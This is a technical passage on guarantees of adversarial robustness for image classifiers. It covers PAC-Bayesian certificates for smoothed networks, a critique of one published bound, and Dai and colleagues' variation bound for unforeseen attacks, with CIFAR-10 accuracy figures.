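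The classifier draws random weights from Q, then takes a vote over copies of the image with random noise added. Noise on the weights alone would make an attack more harmful. An attacker can lower a linear classifier's score by the attack budget times the length of its weight vector, and noise lengthens that vector. For a vector of 3,072 weights with length 1, adding noise of 0.03 to each weight raises the typical length to 1.94. Noise on the image restores robustness because the formula for the safe distance does not contain the weights.

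Mustafa and colleagues computed bounds for a network with 4.8 million parameters on MNIST and one with 41 million on CIFAR-10. They plot the bounds against the attacker's budget but don't list the values. The bounds are below 1 on both datasets, and they report that the bounds barely exceed the share of test images that fail the certificate. On CIFAR-10, unsmoothed networks failed under projected gradient descent more often than the smoothed ones failed the certificate, so the certificate did not reduce robustness overall.

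The size of these bounds is uncertain because the main text and the appendix differ on one step of the calculation. The average loss over Q is unknown, so it is estimated from 300 sampled networks. The allowance for error in this estimate is ln(2/δ) divided by the number of training images in the main text, but by the number of sampled networks in the appendix. The argument supports the appendix's version. For a loss of 0.40 and δ = 0.01, dividing by 300 raises the figure to 0.49, whereas dividing by 15,000 raises it only to 0.41. If the curves follow the main text, the bounds could be looser than they look but still below 1.

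The method also needs a lot of compute. Training and certification on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. With a prior that ignored the data, the final network did no better than guessing, so 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images were used to learn the prior, which left 15,000 for the bound. A developer could instead stop after learning the prior and use these 15,000 images as a held-out test, with a margin of 1.0 point. The PAC-Bayesian bound allows training to continue on them.

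The guarantee is for the average over random weights, so a particular draw may be worse. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) gives a spectral-norm bound for a single network, but Mustafa and colleagues describe such bounds as vacuous for modern networks. Later work has kept to randomised or smoothed classifiers. For example, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) derives a bound for smoothed votes that links the certified distance to the networks' weights.

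Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim a guarantee for ordinary error that needs no randomness. For a large image classifier with a validation error of 0.2, their bound is 0.3. They divide the space of examples into regions. The bound is the training error plus an amount that depends on how many training images fall into each region, but not on the network.

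As stated, this theorem cannot be right. Its bound adds at most 0.3 to that classifier's training error. The theorem explicitly allows the network to depend on the training images, so it also covers a network that has memorised the same images and is wrong on all others. That network has a training error of 0, so the theorem would bound its error by 0.3 too, although its true error is close to 1. The proof seems to go wrong where it fixes the trained network and then treats the training images as fresh draws.

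### When the attack changes

Even a correct guarantee covers only the attacks it was computed for. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, study a developer who trains against one set of attacks and then faces a larger set that contains it. They split the difference between the risk under the new attacks and the training loss under the old ones into two parts: the increase in risk from old to new attacks, and the usual generalisation gap. More training data can shrink the generalisation gap, but the increase in risk would remain even with unlimited data.

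They bound the first part by a quantity called variation. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, from which a final layer computes the answer. For each image, take the two altered versions within the attacker's reach whose features are furthest apart. The variation is the average of this distance over P. If the loss changes by at most c per unit of distance between features, then

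risk under new attacks − risk under old attacks ≤ c · variation under new attacks.

The proof uses the fact that the new attacks can produce both the worst altered image under the old attacks and the worst under the new ones. The features of these two images therefore differ by at most the distance that the variation averages.

Most of their experiments use the network's final scores as the features, and for cross-entropy c is then √2. Suppose a cat picture scores 3 for cat and 1 for dog under the worst old attack, and 1 for cat and 2 for dog under the worst new one. The distance between the two pairs of scores is 2.24, so the bound allows the loss to rise by up to √2 × 2.24, or about 3.2. The loss actually rises by 1.2, from 0.13 to 1.31.

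The developer doesn't know the new attacks, so can't compute the variation under them. Dai and colleagues therefore look for a function that bounds the variation under the new attacks, given the variation under the old ones. They prove that one exists for certain linear features. For neural networks, they measured both variations on 315 saved copies of adversarially trained models and drew the lowest straight line through the origin with no points above it. The slope was 1.72 when the budget per pixel doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, and 16.12 when they went from attacks within a distance of 0.5 to a set that also allowed changes of 8/255 per pixel.

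For linear features the second slope could not exceed 3.5, because those pixel changes move an image by at most 1.74, which is 3.5 times the old distance. The networks were nearly five times worse than this limit. Their slopes were also only measured, not proved to be bounds, so another network may lie above the line.

The effect on accuracy is large. Dai and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, with and without a penalty on variation under that attack. They then tested the networks against this attack combined with others.

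| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Up to 8/255 per pixel | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| Also up to 12/255 per pixel | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| Also any change within a distance of 1 | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Also small spatial distortions | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| All of these and recolouring | 2.5% | 12.6% |

A held-out test would have estimated the first network's accuracy under the training attack to within about a point of 47.5%, but it would not have revealed the 2.5%. The penalty helps against spatial distortions in particular, but it lowers accuracy on unattacked images by ten points. The second network still fails on 87% of images when the attacker can choose among all the attacks.

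Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be quite loose and may not predict the loss under new attacks well. The bound is on cross-entropy, which is at least 0.69 whenever a network's answer is wrong, so the first network's error of 52.5% under the training attack means a loss of at least 0.36. The bound could guarantee an error rate below 100% under new attacks only if the variation were below 0.23, and a change of 0.23 in a single score is enough to reach that limit.

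A developer who tests one attack on generated images and wants a guarantee for other attacks on real images has to add two terms to the measured error. These are PUAT's adversary gap, which covers only the change of images, and variation, which covers only the change of attack. In the cat and dog example, the error under attack was 0.30 on generated pictures and the adversary gap was 0.32. If the new attacks add 0.45, as the full set did for the first CIFAR-10 network, the sum is 1.07, and the guarantee is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.
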